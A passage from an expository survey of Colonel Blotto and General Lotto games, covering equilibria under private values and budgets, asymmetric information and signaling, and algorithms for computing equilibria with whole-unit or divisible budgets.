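2. **The highest opposing bid.** A player must outbid N − 1 independent opponents, so F(b) = b^s, where s = (N − 1)/(n − 1). Since n is greater than N, s is less than 1 and F is strictly concave. Each type therefore has only one best allocation.
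3. **The best reply.** The density of F is s·b^(s−1), so the condition vⱼf(xⱼ) = λ gives xⱼ = (svⱼ/λ)^(1/(1−s)). The exponent 1/(1 − s) equals (n − 1)/(n − N), which is p.
4. **The budget.** The bids add up to (s/λ)ᵖ times the sum of the vⱼᵖ, which is 1. They use exactly the whole budget if λ = s, and then xⱼ = vⱼᵖ.

The rule is therefore the best reply to itself. With two players and three battlefields, p is 2 and α is ½, which gives the sphere example.

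More generally, whenever there is one more battlefield than players, p equals N and each value is uniform on [0, 1]. With three players and four battlefields, for example, each player bids the cube of their value for each battlefield. A player with values (0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55) bids about 0.34, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.17. The most valuable battlefield is worth only 27% more than the least valuable but gets about twice the bid. The player wins the most valuable battlefield with probability 0.49 and the least valuable with probability 0.30, and the expected payoff across all four is 1. Splitting the budget evenly would earn 0.99, and bidding it all on the most valuable battlefield would earn 0.70.

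### What changes with the number of battlefields

For two players, p falls toward 1 as the number of battlefields rises.

| Battlefields (n) | p | Probability that a value is v or less | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | v | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | v^(1/2) | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.33 | v^(1/3) | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.125 | v^(1/8) | 0.004 |

The distribution of types changes from row to row of the table along with the number of battlefields, so we can't conclude from the table that having many battlefields is enough to make players bid almost in proportion to their values. With ten battlefields, half of all values are below 0.004, so most players care about only a few battlefields. The squares of a player's ten bids add up to 0.53 on average, slightly more than the 0.5 they would add up to if the player split the budget evenly between two battlefields.

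We can add battlefields without changing the distribution of each value by using several spheres. Suppose there are six battlefields in two groups of three, and each player draws the values for each group from a separate eighth of a sphere. Each value is still uniform on [0, 1], and the six squares add up to 2, so the equilibrium bid is vⱼ²/2 by the same algebra as before. The exponent stays at 2 however many groups of three we add, and the bids match the continuum rule.

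The exponent p is also hard to compare between games with different numbers of players. With five battlefields, going from two players to four raises p from 1.33 to 4 but leaves the distribution of bids unchanged, because α depends only on the number of battlefields. Values are closer together with four players, and the higher exponent only offsets this.

The theorem does not cover games with at least as many players as battlefields. If the numbers were equal (n = N), the same distribution of bids would make F(b) = b, and every type would do best by putting its whole budget on its favorite battlefield. With fewer battlefields than players (n < N), F would be convex and the advantage of concentrating would be greater. Ewerhart and Kovenock's other theorem, on games in which everyone concentrates on a favorite, covers only some of these cases. With ten players, for example, it applies to up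 to four battlefields, while the Dirichlet construction requires at least 11.

### Independent values

On the sphere, a player with one high value must have lower values elsewhere. Values that are independent across battlefields seem more natural, and the equilibrium also has a formula for some independent distributions.

Akyol (2014) found such a class for two players in *Essays on mechanism design without transfers*, while studying the course-bidding systems of several business schools. Students in these systems bid for places with a fixed number of points that are worth nothing elsewhere. If each place goes to the highest bidder, this is a Blotto game with private values.

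Because only relative values matter, Akyol's solution applies whenever the values can be rescaled to lie on a sphere with the right distribution.

With two players and three battlefields, half-normal values have this property. A half-normal value is the absolute value of a draw from a bell curve centered on zero. The joint density of three such draws depends only on their distance from the origin, so every direction is equally likely. Rescaling the values to lie on the unit sphere therefore gives exactly Kovenock and Roberson's distribution, and the equilibrium bids are

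xⱼ = vⱼ²/(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²).

A player with values (2, 2, 1) therefore bids 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, just like one with values (⅔, ⅔, ⅓).

Ewerhart and Kovenock extend this result to more players. For independent values, the density of each value must be proportional to

v^(pα−1) exp(−vᵖ),

with p and α as before. (One example in their working paper gives the first exponent as α − 1, which does not fit their general theorem.) Under this density, the numbers vⱼᵖ follow a gamma distribution, and dividing independent gamma variables by their sum is a standard way to produce Dirichlet shares. The equilibrium bids are

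xⱼ = vⱼᵖ/(v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ).

If there is exactly one more battlefield than there are players, pα is 1 and the density is proportional to exp(−vᴺ), which is highest at zero but finite there. With more battlefields, the density grows without limit as v approaches zero, so very low values are common.

The general theorem also holds when the overall size of each player's values follows almost any distribution, which can differ between players. The equilibrium bids stay the same, and players don't need to know the overall size of their rivals' values.

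### Payoffs

In the games where the vⱼᵖ add up to 1, a bid of vⱼᵖ wins with probability vⱼᵖ⁻¹. Every type's expected payoff is therefore the sum of the vⱼᵖ, which is 1.

This differs from an all-pay auction for a single prize, where a bidder with a higher value expects a larger profit. Economists call such a gain from private information an information rent. In the first version of their paper (2019), Ewerhart and Kovenock wrote that players never enjoy an information rent. In the 2021 version, they wrote that differences in these rents cancel out across battlefields. The later wording is less likely to mislead, since private values benefit the players. In the sphere example, deciding every battlefield by a coin toss would give a type at most 0.87.

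The equal payoffs also depend on how the values are scaled. A player with values (1, 0, 0) earns 1 by winning everything they care about. A player who values all three battlefields equally, at about 0.58 each, also earns 1, but this is only 58% of the total they could win. Players who care mostly about one battlefield therefore earn a larger share of what they could win.

With independent values, types no longer earn the same amount. The expected payoff is

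(v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)^(1/p),

so doubling all of a player's values doubles the payoff. The player with values (2, 2, 1) earns 3, for example, by winning each battlefield exactly as often as the player with values (⅔, ⅔, ⅓).

Akyol compares the points system with methods that use only people's rankings of the objects and under which no one gains by misreporting. He shows that every type does better with points in all the cases for which he has a formula.

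In the sphere example, suppose each battlefield goes to the player who ranks it higher, with ties broken by a coin toss. A player then wins their first, second and third choices with probabilities 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The type that does best under this method has values in the ratio 5:3:1 and earns 0.986, less than the 1 that every type earns when players bid points. Unlike rankings, bids can distinguish a player who strongly prefers one battlefield from a player who barely prefers it.

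### Efficiency

On the sphere, both players use the same increasing rule, so each battlefield goes to the player who values it more. This maximizes their total payoff, which is 2, compared with an average of 1.5 if a coin toss decided each battlefield. The same holds in Ewerhart and Kovenock's larger games, as long as the vⱼᵖ add up to 1 for every player.

With independent values, some of this efficiency is lost, because bids reflect only relative values. Ewerhart and Kovenock do not measure the loss, but for two players with half-normal values and three battlefields, we can calculate it directly. Measured in standard deviations of the original bell curve, the average total payoff per battlefield is

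- 0.80 if a coin toss decides who wins,
- 1.06 in equilibrium, and
- 1.13 if the player with the higher value always wins.

Equilibrium play therefore achieves about 80% of the largest possible gain over coin tosses. This is close to the 82% that Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer calculated for two battlefields, although the losses have different causes. In their game, both players' values added up to the same total, but players could express only which battlefield they preferred. Here, players can express how strongly they prefer one battlefield to another, but not how much they care overall. The loss would be larger if players differed more in how much they cared.

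### Unequal budgets

The formulas above require equal budgets. A player with a smaller budget cannot use the same bids, and scaling them all down changes how often each bid wins. Ewerhart and Kovenock leave the general case open but solve a case in which the smaller budget is little more than 1/n of the larger one.

With the stronger player's budget set to 1 and n battlefields, their result applies when the weaker player's budget r is at least 1/n but less than 2/(2n − 1). For three battlefields, r must be at least ⅓ but less than 0.4. The distribution of each player's values must be symmetric across battlefields, and no player may value two battlefields equally.

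Suppose r is 0.35. The stronger player bids slightly more than 0.35 on each of their two favorite battlefields, which secures both, and puts the remaining budget, almost 0.30, on the third. The weaker player bids all 0.35 on their own favorite and wins it only if the stronger player values it least, which happens with probability ⅓.

Neither player can do better. The stronger player's budget is too small to bid more than 0.35 on every battlefield, so one is always open to attack. They lose least by leaving open the one they value least, and the weaker player does not know which one that is. The weaker player would not gain by splitting their budget evenly between two battlefields, because a bid of 0.175 loses even to the stronger player's smallest bid. The upper limit on r keeps that smallest bid above r/2.

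This equilibrium does not depend on a special distribution of values, because each player only needs to know which battlefield they value most or least. If both players knew all the values, the weaker player could attack the battlefield that the stronger player valued least.

### Networks of players

The theorem also applies to networks in which each player competes on only n of the battlefields and N players compete on each one. The same rule is an equilibrium because a player's best reply depends on the distribution of opposing bids on each battlefield, but not on whether the same opponent makes all of them.

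Four countries on a globe can each share a border with the other three. Each country then contests three borders, with a different rival on each. If each country's values are drawn independently from Kovenock and Roberson's sphere, every country should bid the square of its value for each border.

In another of Ewerhart and Kovenock's examples, the players are the six faces of a cube and the battlefields are its eight corners. Each player competes at the four corners of its face, and three players compete at each corner. The players therefore use the rule for three players and four battlefields, and bid the cubes of their values.

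### How special the distributions are

In Kovenock and Roberson's example, the proof of the equilibrium uses only the facts that each of a player's values is uniform on [0, 1] and that their squares add up to 1. The same equilibrium therefore holds for any distribution with these two properties, not only the uniform distribution on a sphere.

For example, suppose we keep only the types who rank the battlefields 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2, from highest value to lowest. A player's favorite battlefield then determines the order of the other two. Each battlefield still receives a player's highest, middle and lowest values equally often, so each value remains uniform on [0, 1], and players should still bid the squares of their values.

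For two players, other distributions of a single value can also work. In the all-pay auction, the density of bids f(x) is a constant divided by v, where v is the value at which a player bids x. Players with higher values bid more, so the density falls as bids rise. The theorem on decreasing densities that Perchet and colleagues used for couplings then implies that we can correlate a player's n values so that their all-pay bids always add up to the same total, as long as the highest bid is at most n times the average. Scaling these bids to fit the budget gives an equilibrium. This conclusion follows directly from the theorem, but no published paper appears to draw it.

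If values are uniform on [0, 1], the highest all-pay bid is three times the average bid, so suitable joint distributions exist for any n ≥ 3. They also exist for any n ≥ 3 if values are uniform on [1, 1.1], where the ratio is 2.03. In Ewerhart and Kovenock's two-player games, the ratio is exactly n, so the highest bid uses the whole budget. If low values were any more common in this family of distributions, the highest bid would exceed the budget.

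The joint distribution is still a strong restriction. Given the distribution of a single value, we have to choose how a player's values vary together, and there is usually no reason to expect real preferences to vary that way. For example, no player on the sphere can have three high values. Rescaling relaxes this restriction, but relative values must still have the right distribution.

Most simple distributions don't meet this requirement. Suppose three values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the rival bids in proportion to the squares of their values. For bids up to ⅓, the chance of winning is then

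F(x) = 0.765√(x/(1 − x)),

instead of √x. A bid of 0.1 wins with probability 0.26 instead of 0.32. The density of F falls until the bid reaches ¼ but then starts to rise, so F is not concave. A player who values all three battlefields at 1 would expect 1.623 from an even split, as the rule prescribes, but 1.628 from bidding 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium, although this player gains only 0.3% by departing from it.

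The formulas also do not cover values that always add up to a fixed total, with every combination equally likely. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer used such values in their experiments and had to compute the equilibria numerically for three and six battlefields.

It is also not known whether the equilibria with explicit formulas are the only ones. Ewerhart and Kovenock prove that their rule is an equilibrium but do not claim that it is unique. Each type has exactly one best allocation if all opponents follow the rule, but this does not rule out equilibria in which opponents do something else. The all-pay auction with two bidders and private values has a unique equilibrium, but the cost of a bid is fixed there. In the Blotto game, the shadow price depends on how opponents bid, and could differ between types or between players in another equilibrium. Players might also treat battlefields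 differently, even if values have the same distribution on each.

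## Private budgets and one-sided information

Adamo and Matros study a game in which the battlefields' values are common knowledge and budgets are private, the reverse of the last section's assumptions. All types rank the battlefields alike and differ only in their budgets, which makes the equilibrium much easier to find.

### Private budgets on both sides

Let N players draw their budgets independently from the same distribution H on [0, 1], and let the battlefield values add up to 1. The probability that every rival has a budget of t or less is M(t) = H(t)ᴺ⁻¹.

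Suppose all players follow the same rule, in which a player with budget b bids βⱼ(b) on battlefield j and every bid rises smoothly with b. A player then outbids exactly those rivals who have less to spend. Bidding on battlefield j as if b were slightly larger adds to the expected payoff at the rate vⱼM′(b) and to the cost at the rate βⱼ′(b). In equilibrium the ratio of gain to cost must be the same on every battlefield, so the slopes βⱼ′(b) are proportional to the values. The bids add up to b, so their slopes add up to 1, and each slope is simply vⱼ. The only possible rule of this kind is therefore

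βⱼ(b) = vⱼb,

which splits the budget in proportion to the values.

To check that this rule is an equilibrium, suppose all rivals follow it. The highest opposing bid on battlefield j is then vⱼ times the largest rival budget, so a bid of xⱼ wins with probability M(xⱼ/vⱼ). An allocation earns

v₁M(x₁/v₁) + … + vₙM(xₙ/vₙ),

which is a weighted average of values of M. If M is concave, this average is at most M evaluated at the average of the ratios xⱼ/vⱼ. That average is x₁ + … + xₙ, which cannot exceed b. No allocation therefore earns more than M(b), and the proportional split earns exactly that.

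The rule fails if M is not concave, because a player whose budget lies where M curves upward gains by moving a little money from one battlefield to another, in either direction.

Adamo and Matros illustrate this with two battlefields worth 0.75 and 0.25 and the budget distribution H(t) = t^(2/3). With two players, M is also t^(2/3), which is concave, but with three players it is t^(4/3), which is convex. The table gives the expected payoffs of a player with a budget of 0.8 whose rivals follow the proportional rule.

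| Bids | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.20 (proportional) | 0.862 | 0.743 |
| 0.55 and 0.25 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| 0.75 and 0.05 | 0.836 | 0.779 |

No rival bids more than 0.75 on the first battlefield or 0.25 on the second, so a player can guarantee a win on either one by bidding above the maximum there. With two players, this gives up too much on the other battlefield, but with three it is worthwhile because a middling bid is less likely to beat both rivals.

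Adamo and Matros note that for any given H, the condition fails once there are enough players. With H(t) = tᵃ, for example, M is concave only if a is at most 1/(N − 1). Uniform budgets (a = 1) meet this condition with two players but not with three. With ten players, a can be at most 1/9, so the median budget is less than 0.2% of the largest possible budget. This problem did not arise in the continuum game with private values.

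### The largest budget wins everything

Under the proportional rule, every player contests every battlefield, but the player with the largest budget wins them all. The expected payoff M(b) is therefore the probability of having the largest budget.

In the earlier example with five equal battlefields and known budgets of 1 and 0.8, the weaker player won two battlefields on average. If the same two players follow the proportional rule, the weaker one wins none. Players accept this risk because they don't know the rival's budget. If a rival with 0.81 follows the rule on battlefields worth 0.75 and 0.25, it bids 0.6075 and 0.2025. A player with 0.8 who knew this could bid 0.61 and 0.19 and win the more valuable battlefield.

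When values are private, players divide the battlefields according to how much each player values them, as in the sphere example. They cannot do this when budgets are private and values are common, because all players value a given battlefield the same, so the total payoff is the same whoever wins.

The coupling problem also has an unusual solution when budgets are private. With two players and uniformly distributed budgets, each player's bid on battlefield j is uniform on [0, vⱼ], as in the General Lotto solution for two players with known budgets of ½, the average budget here. But because the budget itself varies, a player's bids rise and fall together instead of offsetting one another.

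### One player knows the values of two battlefields

Each player in the cases so far knew something that the others did not. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2019) give one player better information and the other a larger budget. Each battlefield is worth the same to both players, but the values are random, and only the weaker player sees them before bidding. The informed player has a budget of r < 1, and the uninformed player has a budget of 1.

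Suppose there are two battlefields, one worth 0.75 and the other 0.25, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. If r is 0.6, the informed player can bid all 0.6 on the valuable battlefield. The uninformed player can protect only one battlefield against that bid, and has to choose it at random. The informed player wins 0.75 half the time, for an average of 0.375. If neither player knew the values, each battlefield would be worth 0.5 on average, and the weaker player would expect only 0.25.

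For other budgets, let m again be the largest whole number for which m(1 − r) ≤ 1, and let c be the ratio of the larger value to the smaller. For r between ½ and 1, Paarporn and colleagues prove that the informed player's expected share of the total value is ½ − 1/(2D), where

- D = 2(1 + c + … + c^((m−1)/2)) − 1 if m is odd, and
- D = (1 + c)(1 + c + … + c^(m/2−1)) if m is even.

Without the information, D would equal m. With values of 0.75 and 0.25, c is 3, and the shares are as follows.

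| Weaker player's budget (r) | Share if neither player is informed | Share if the weaker player is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.469 |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.499 |

Information helps most when the weaker player has little to spend and one battlefield is worth much more than the other. But it never raises that player's share to half, because the uninformed player can always pick a battlefield in advance and bid slightly more than r on it, which secures half the total value on average. These formulas assume that the two cases are equally likely. Paarporn and colleagues could not solve the game for other odds.

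### Three battlefields

With three battlefields, Paarporn and colleagues turn to the General Lotto game, where budgets need to hold only on average. One battlefield is worth more than the others, and it is equally likely to be any of the three. If the other two are each worth a fraction α of the most valuable one and r is between ⅓ and 1, the informed player's share is

[1 + (1 − 1/(3r))(1 − α + 3αr)] / (2(1 + 2α)).

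Without information, it would be r/2.

If three battlefields are worth 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an informed player with half the rival's budget wins 54% of the total value, compared with 25% without the information. To win half the total value, the informed player needs about 44% of the rival's budget. That rises to about 80% when the battlefield values are closer together, at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

These numbers also measure the value of information. A player whose budget equals the rival's could give up 56% of it to learn which battlefield is worth 0.8, but only 20% to learn which is worth 0.5. Information is worth at most two-thirds of the budget, in the limit where a single battlefield holds all the value. In that case the uninformed player spreads its budget over three battlefields while the informed player spends on only one, so each unit of the informed player's budget counts as much as three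 of the rival's.

### Which of these results survive strict budgets

General Lotto solutions carry over to the Blotto game when each player's bids can be coupled so that they always sum to the budget, which is sometimes possible. One example has equal budgets of 1 and battlefields worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The informed player bids uniformly on [0.4, 0.8] on the most valuable battlefield and uniformly on [0, 0.4] on each of the others. Because the three ranges have the same length, the player can draw the bids by rescaling the t recipe for three equal battlefields, then add 0.4 to the most valuable battlefield's bid, so that the total is always 1. The uninformed player guesses at random which battlefield is the most valuable and bids as an informed player would if that guess were right.

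Within these ranges, an extra unit of budget is worth 5/12 on every battlefield to either player, so neither can gain by shifting budget between battlefields. The informed player wins 7/12 of the total value on average and the uninformed player 5/12, so information gives an advantage in the Blotto game when budgets are equal. The theorem on decreasing densities for such couplings implies that the General Lotto solution carries over to the Blotto game in this way whenever budgets are equal, the two less valuable battlefields have the same value, and the most valuable one holds at most two-thirds of the total.

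The General Lotto results for a much weaker informed player do not carry over to the Blotto game, because if r is ⅔ or less, the General Lotto solution has the informed player make some bids larger than their whole budget. With values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and r = 0.45, the informed player wins 51% of the total value in the General Lotto game but at most 33% in the Blotto game. There, the uninformed player can bid ½ on each of two battlefields, which the informed player cannot match, and each battlefield is worth a third of the total on average.

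Paarporn and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that for any number of battlefields, the uninformed player gets at least half the total value if r is less than 2/n for even n, or 2/(n + 1) for odd n.

### A budget known to one side

A player's budget may also be private. In *Incomplete and Asymmetric Information in General Lotto Games*, Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues solve the General Lotto game in which one player's budget is either high or low and only that player knows which. The other player's budget is public, and both players know the battlefield values.

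If the uninformed player has a larger budget than either type of rival, learning the rival's budget does not help them. With common values, the stronger player's equilibrium bids depend only on their own budget, so they would bid the same way whichever budget the rival has. With the stronger player's budget and the total value of the battlefields both set to 1, the same reasoning applies in the Blotto game as long as no battlefield is worth more than half the rival's lowest possible budget. The reasoning also holds for any number of possible budgets.

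Information matters when the rival might be stronger. Suppose the uninformed player has a budget of 1 and the rival has a budget of 2.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. With n equal battlefields, the players bid as follows on each.

- The strong type bids uniformly between 1.45/n and 3.55/n.
- The weak type bids zero with probability 0.31 and otherwise uniformly up to 1.45/n.
- The uninformed player bids in the weak type's range with probability 0.84 and in the strong type's range with probability 0.16, uniformly within each.

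The strong type wins 92% of the total value on average and the weak type 29%, which leaves the uninformed player with 39%. If the uninformed player knew the rival's budget, they would win 20% against the strong type and 75% against the weak type, for an average of 47.5%. The information would raise their payoff by 21%. Paarporn and colleagues find that when one possible budget is five times the other, the improvement peaks at about 23%.

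These strategies carry over to the Blotto game if there are at least four equal battlefields. With that many, the highest bid, 3.55/n, is within the uninformed player's budget, and the weak type's highest bid, 1.45/n, is within its budget of 0.5. The density of each player's bids never increases over its range, so the coupling theorem applies again.

An uninformed player who is weak enough does not compete against the strong type. For example, if the rival's budget is equally likely to be 4 or 0.8, a player with a budget of 1 bids as if the rival certainly had 0.8 and concedes every battlefield to a rival with 4.

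### Revealing or hiding strength

The player with the private budget may do better by revealing something about it. In *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022), this player can commit in advance to a signaling policy. The opponent sees the signal and then decides how many resources to buy.

Suppose the total value is 1, resources cost the opponent 0.5 per unit, and the player's budget is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.5. The opponent stays out if the player's expected budget is at least 1. Without a signal, the expected budget is 0.85, so the opponent buys resources and competes, and the player wins 46% of the value on average.

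The best policy is to signal "high" whenever the budget is high, and also 40% of the time when it is low. After a "high" signal, the budget is high with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%, and the expected budget is exactly 1. The opponent therefore stays out after a "high" signal, which occurs 70% of the time, and the player's average share rises to 81%. For some costs and probabilities, Paarporn and Brown find that signaling nearly doubles the player's payoff. The gain comes from persuading the opponent not to invest, so it would disappear if the opponent's budget were already fixed and free to use.

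Paarporn and colleagues consider a commander who divides resources between two subordinates, each facing a separate opponent. A commander who chooses the division at random and keeps it secret can earn up to four times as much as with the best fixed division.

Players can also announce their bids instead of their budgets. In *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021), Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues let one player publicly commit resources to some battlefields before the rest of the game. When both players assign the same values to the battlefields, a weaker player never gains from this, but a stronger one sometimes gains by committing more than the rival's entire budget to a valuable battlefield. When their values differ, even a weaker player can gain, because the rival may care little about the chosen battlefield.

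### Seeing the rival's bids

Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf (2024), in *General Lotto Games with Scouts*, give a particularly simple exchange rate between information and strength. The weaker player has a budget of r and, with probability u, sees the stronger player's bid on a battlefield before choosing their own. Ties go to the weaker player, who can therefore win by matching the bid exactly. If u ≤ r ≤ 1, the weaker player's expected share is

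(u + r)/2.

The stronger player still bids uniformly, with an average of 1. The weaker player spends u on average to match every bid the scouts reveal, and wins a share u of the value. The remaining budget, r − u, wins ½ per unit as usual, for a total share of u + (r − u)/2. Raising the chance of seeing a bid by 10 percentage points therefore increases the weaker player's share as much as adding 10% of the rival's budget to their own. With r = 0.5, scouts that succeed 30% of the time raise the weaker player's share from 25% to 40%. This strategy requires a budget limit that holds only on average, because the amount spent on matching depends on the rival's bids.

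Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026), in *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, study a game in which the resources themselves have information. There are two battlefields, and attacking troops desert if they think their chance of capture is above some threshold. If the troops know only the generals' mixed strategies, the game may have no equilibrium. With two troops on each side, for example, none exists for thresholds from ½ up to but not including ⅔. In this range, the defender cannot guarantee that the attacking troops will desert, but the attacker cannot safely ignore the possibility.

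## Computing equilibria when both players know the values

The formulas for equilibrium strategies cover only some combinations of budgets and values. When two players agree on what each battlefield is worth, algorithms can compute equilibria in the remaining cases, exactly or to any chosen accuracy. The method depends on whether budgets come in whole units, like soldiers, or are divisible, like money.

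### Too many allocations to list

A player with B whole units and n battlefields has C(B + n − 1, n − 1) possible allocations, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 units and 3 battlefields there are 10, but with 100 units and 10 battlefields there are about 4.3 trillion.

Any two-player constant-sum game with a finite number of allocations can be solved as a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The standard version has a variable for each of one player's allocations and a constraint for each of the other's. It therefore needs the payoff for every pair of allocations, and there are nearly 2 × 10²⁵ pairs here.

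*From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) presents the first algorithm that avoids this table and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of B and n. The algorithm stores only the marginal distributions, which determine the payoffs. With 100 units and 10 battlefields, it stores 1,010 numbers, one for each possible bid on each battlefield.

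Some lists of marginal distributions have no coupling within the budget, and ruling them out takes exponentially many constraints. Ahmadinejad and colleagues therefore used the ellipsoid method, which doesn't need a full list of constraints, only a way to find one that a proposed solution violates. They showed that finding a violated constraint reduces to finding the best single allocation when every possible bid on every battlefield has a known score, which is easy to do one battlefield at a time.

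The algorithm is too slow to use. Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, put its running time on the order of B¹²n⁴ for B units and n battlefields, which is about 10²⁸ steps when B is 100 and n is 10.

### Allocations as paths through a graph

Behnezhad and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid method with a much smaller linear program, which also appears in their journal article *Fast and Simple Solutions of Blotto Games* (2022). They represent an allocation as a path through a graph. Each point in the graph represents the number of battlefields covered so far and the total units assigned to them. With 3 units and 3 battlefields, the allocation (0, 1, 2) is the path on which the total is 0 after the first battlefield, 1 after the second and 3 after the third.

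A mixed strategy is a flow of probability along these paths. Suppose a player chooses (3, 0, 0) with probability 0.3, (2, 0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2, 1) with probability 0.3. After the first battlefield, 0.3 of the flow is at a total of 0, 0.4 at 2 and 0.3 at 3. After the second, 0.7 is at 2 and 0.3 at 3, and after the third all of it is at 3.

The flow between one battlefield and the next gives the marginal distributions, which determine the opponent's chance of winning with each bid. If a tie counts as half a win, the chances are as follows.

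| Opponent's bid | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First battlefield | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Second battlefield | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Third battlefield | 0.15 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

The opponent's best reply is the path with the highest total. On the first two battlefields, the most the opponent can win with 0, 1, 2 or 3 units is 0.50, 0.85, 1.00 or 1.20. Placing the remaining units on the third battlefield raises these totals to 1.50, 1.85, 1.65 and 1.35. The best reply is therefore (0, 1, 2), which wins 1.85 battlefields on average. This step-by-step method, called dynamic programming, avoids listing complete allocations.

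The linear program chooses the flow that minimizes the opponent's best total. Its constraints require the flow to start at 1, never be negative, and be equal into and out of each intermediate point. Further constraints encode the calculation of the opponent's best total described above.

In this small game the lowest possible total is 1.5, which the player can achieve by always choosing (1, 1, 1). An opponent who bids 2 on one battlefield must leave another empty, so a fixed allocation can be an equilibrium strategy when units are indivisible.

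To turn a flow back into a mixed strategy, the player finds a path with positive flow on every step and gives the corresponding allocation a probability equal to the smallest of those flows. The player then subtracts this amount from every step on the path and repeats until no flow is left. Each round uses up the flow on at least one step. With 100 units and 10 battlefields, the graph has 51,510 steps, so the player never needs more than 51,510 of the 4.3 trillion possible allocations.

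The linear program has on the order of nB² constraints, and Behnezhad and colleagues prove that any linear description of the strategies needs at least that many, up to a constant factor. With c kinds of resource, such as money and volunteers, the number rises to the order of nB²ᶜ. Behnezhad and colleagues also ran the program on games with equally valuable battlefields and found that Roberson's solution for divisible budgets closely predicts the payoffs.

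### Learning an approximate equilibrium

*Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated repeated play instead of a linear program. In each round, a player is more likely to choose allocations that would have done well in earlier rounds. If both players do this, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of allocations, and for 4.3 trillion allocations the natural logarithm is only about 29.

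A direct implementation of the multiplicative weights method would have to update a weight for every allocation in every round. But an allocation's weight is the product of separate weights for each of its bids, so Beaglehole and colleagues use dynamic programming to draw allocations with approximately the right probabilities.

If payoffs are within a fixed range, finding an ε-equilibrium takes time of order n⁴(log B)⁴/ε⁶, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Raising B, the number of units, from a thousand to a million therefore multiplies the main term by only 16. When B is at most of order n², a faster version takes time of order n²B/ε².

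The method is also useful against an opponent who does not play an equilibrium strategy. Over many rounds, a player who uses it does almost as well as they would have done with the best fixed allocation chosen in hindsight.

### Formulas for whole units

For whole-unit games with equally valuable battlefields, Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*, gave explicit solutions to all games with equal budgets and some with slightly unequal budgets.

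For example, suppose both players have 100 units and there are 10 battlefields. A player can use the pairing method from earlier, drawing an odd number k from 1 to 19 for each pair and bidding k on one battlefield and 20 − k on the other. Against this strategy, an opposing bid of y wins with probability y/20, for every whole number y up to 20. With 100 units, the opponent therefore wins at most five battlefields on average.

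Hart's method couples the equilibrium bids of a whole-unit General Lotto game. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, applies it to unequal budgets and adds a restricted version of the Lotto game for cases where the original does not work. With 10 battlefields and 100 units for the stronger player, his formulas cover a weaker player with 10 units or with 18 to 99. A weaker player with fewer than 10 units loses every battlefield, because the stronger player can put 10 units on each.

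No formula is known for 11 to 17 units, although the linear program can solve any one of these games. Six small games with three battlefields, such as 7 units against 5, also lack a formula.

### Why a finer grid may not help

When budgets are divisible, an obvious approach is to restrict bids to a grid, such as whole cents, and solve the resulting game. Whether this works depends on how much an opponent can gain by bidding between grid points.

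In the last example, suppose the units are dollars and the opponent may also bid cents. A bid of $9.01 beats five of the ten odd numbers, so it wins half the time. The opponent can make this bid on nine battlefields and put the remaining $18.91 on the tenth, winning an average of 5.4 battlefields instead of 5. If the first player used the same strategy with odd numbers of dimes instead of dollars, the opponent could win an average of only 5.04, so a finer grid helps the first player here.

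Bichler and Ghosh give an example in which it does not. The example has two equally valuable battlefields, and r is ⅔. On one grid, the stronger player has 300 units and the weaker has 200. The weaker player chooses among (0, 200), (100, 100) and (200, 0) with equal probability, and the stronger player bids as follows.

| Stronger player's bids | Probability |
|---|---|
| 99 and 201 | ⅓ |
| 101 and 199 | ⅙ |
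| 200 and 100 | ⅓ |
| 201 and 99 | ⅙ |

These strategies are an exact equilibrium if all bids must be whole units, and the weaker player wins ⅓ of the total value. But if half units are allowed, the weaker player can bid 99.5 and 100.5, which loses both battlefields only against (101, 199) and wins one otherwise. This raises the weaker player's share by 1/12 of the total value, to 5/12.

Whole-unit bids can't achieve this because beating 99 on the first battlefield takes 100 units and beating 100 on the second takes 101, one more in total than the weaker player has. A finer grid has the same problem. With 3,000 units against 2,000, the stronger player can bid 999 and 1,000 on those battlefields, and beating both takes 2,001 units, again one more than the weaker player has. The gain from bidding off the grid is still 1/12.

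The grid equilibrium gives the correct payoffs for the divisible game, ⅔ and ⅓, but the stronger player's strategy, and only that strategy, can be exploited there. Other equilibria of the same grid game may be harder to exploit, but an algorithm that returns an arbitrary equilibrium is not guaranteed to find one of them.

### Exact equilibria when no battlefield is too valuable

Perchet and colleagues proved that both players can couple their General Lotto bids within their budgets if no battlefield is worth more than r/2. The remaining task is to sample from such a coupling quickly, which Bichler and Ghosh do exactly, in time proportional to n.

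Suppose r is 0.7 and the battlefields are worth 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The weaker player should contest each battlefield with probability 0.7 and, when contesting it, bid uniformly from 0 up to 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The algorithm draws an allocation in three steps.

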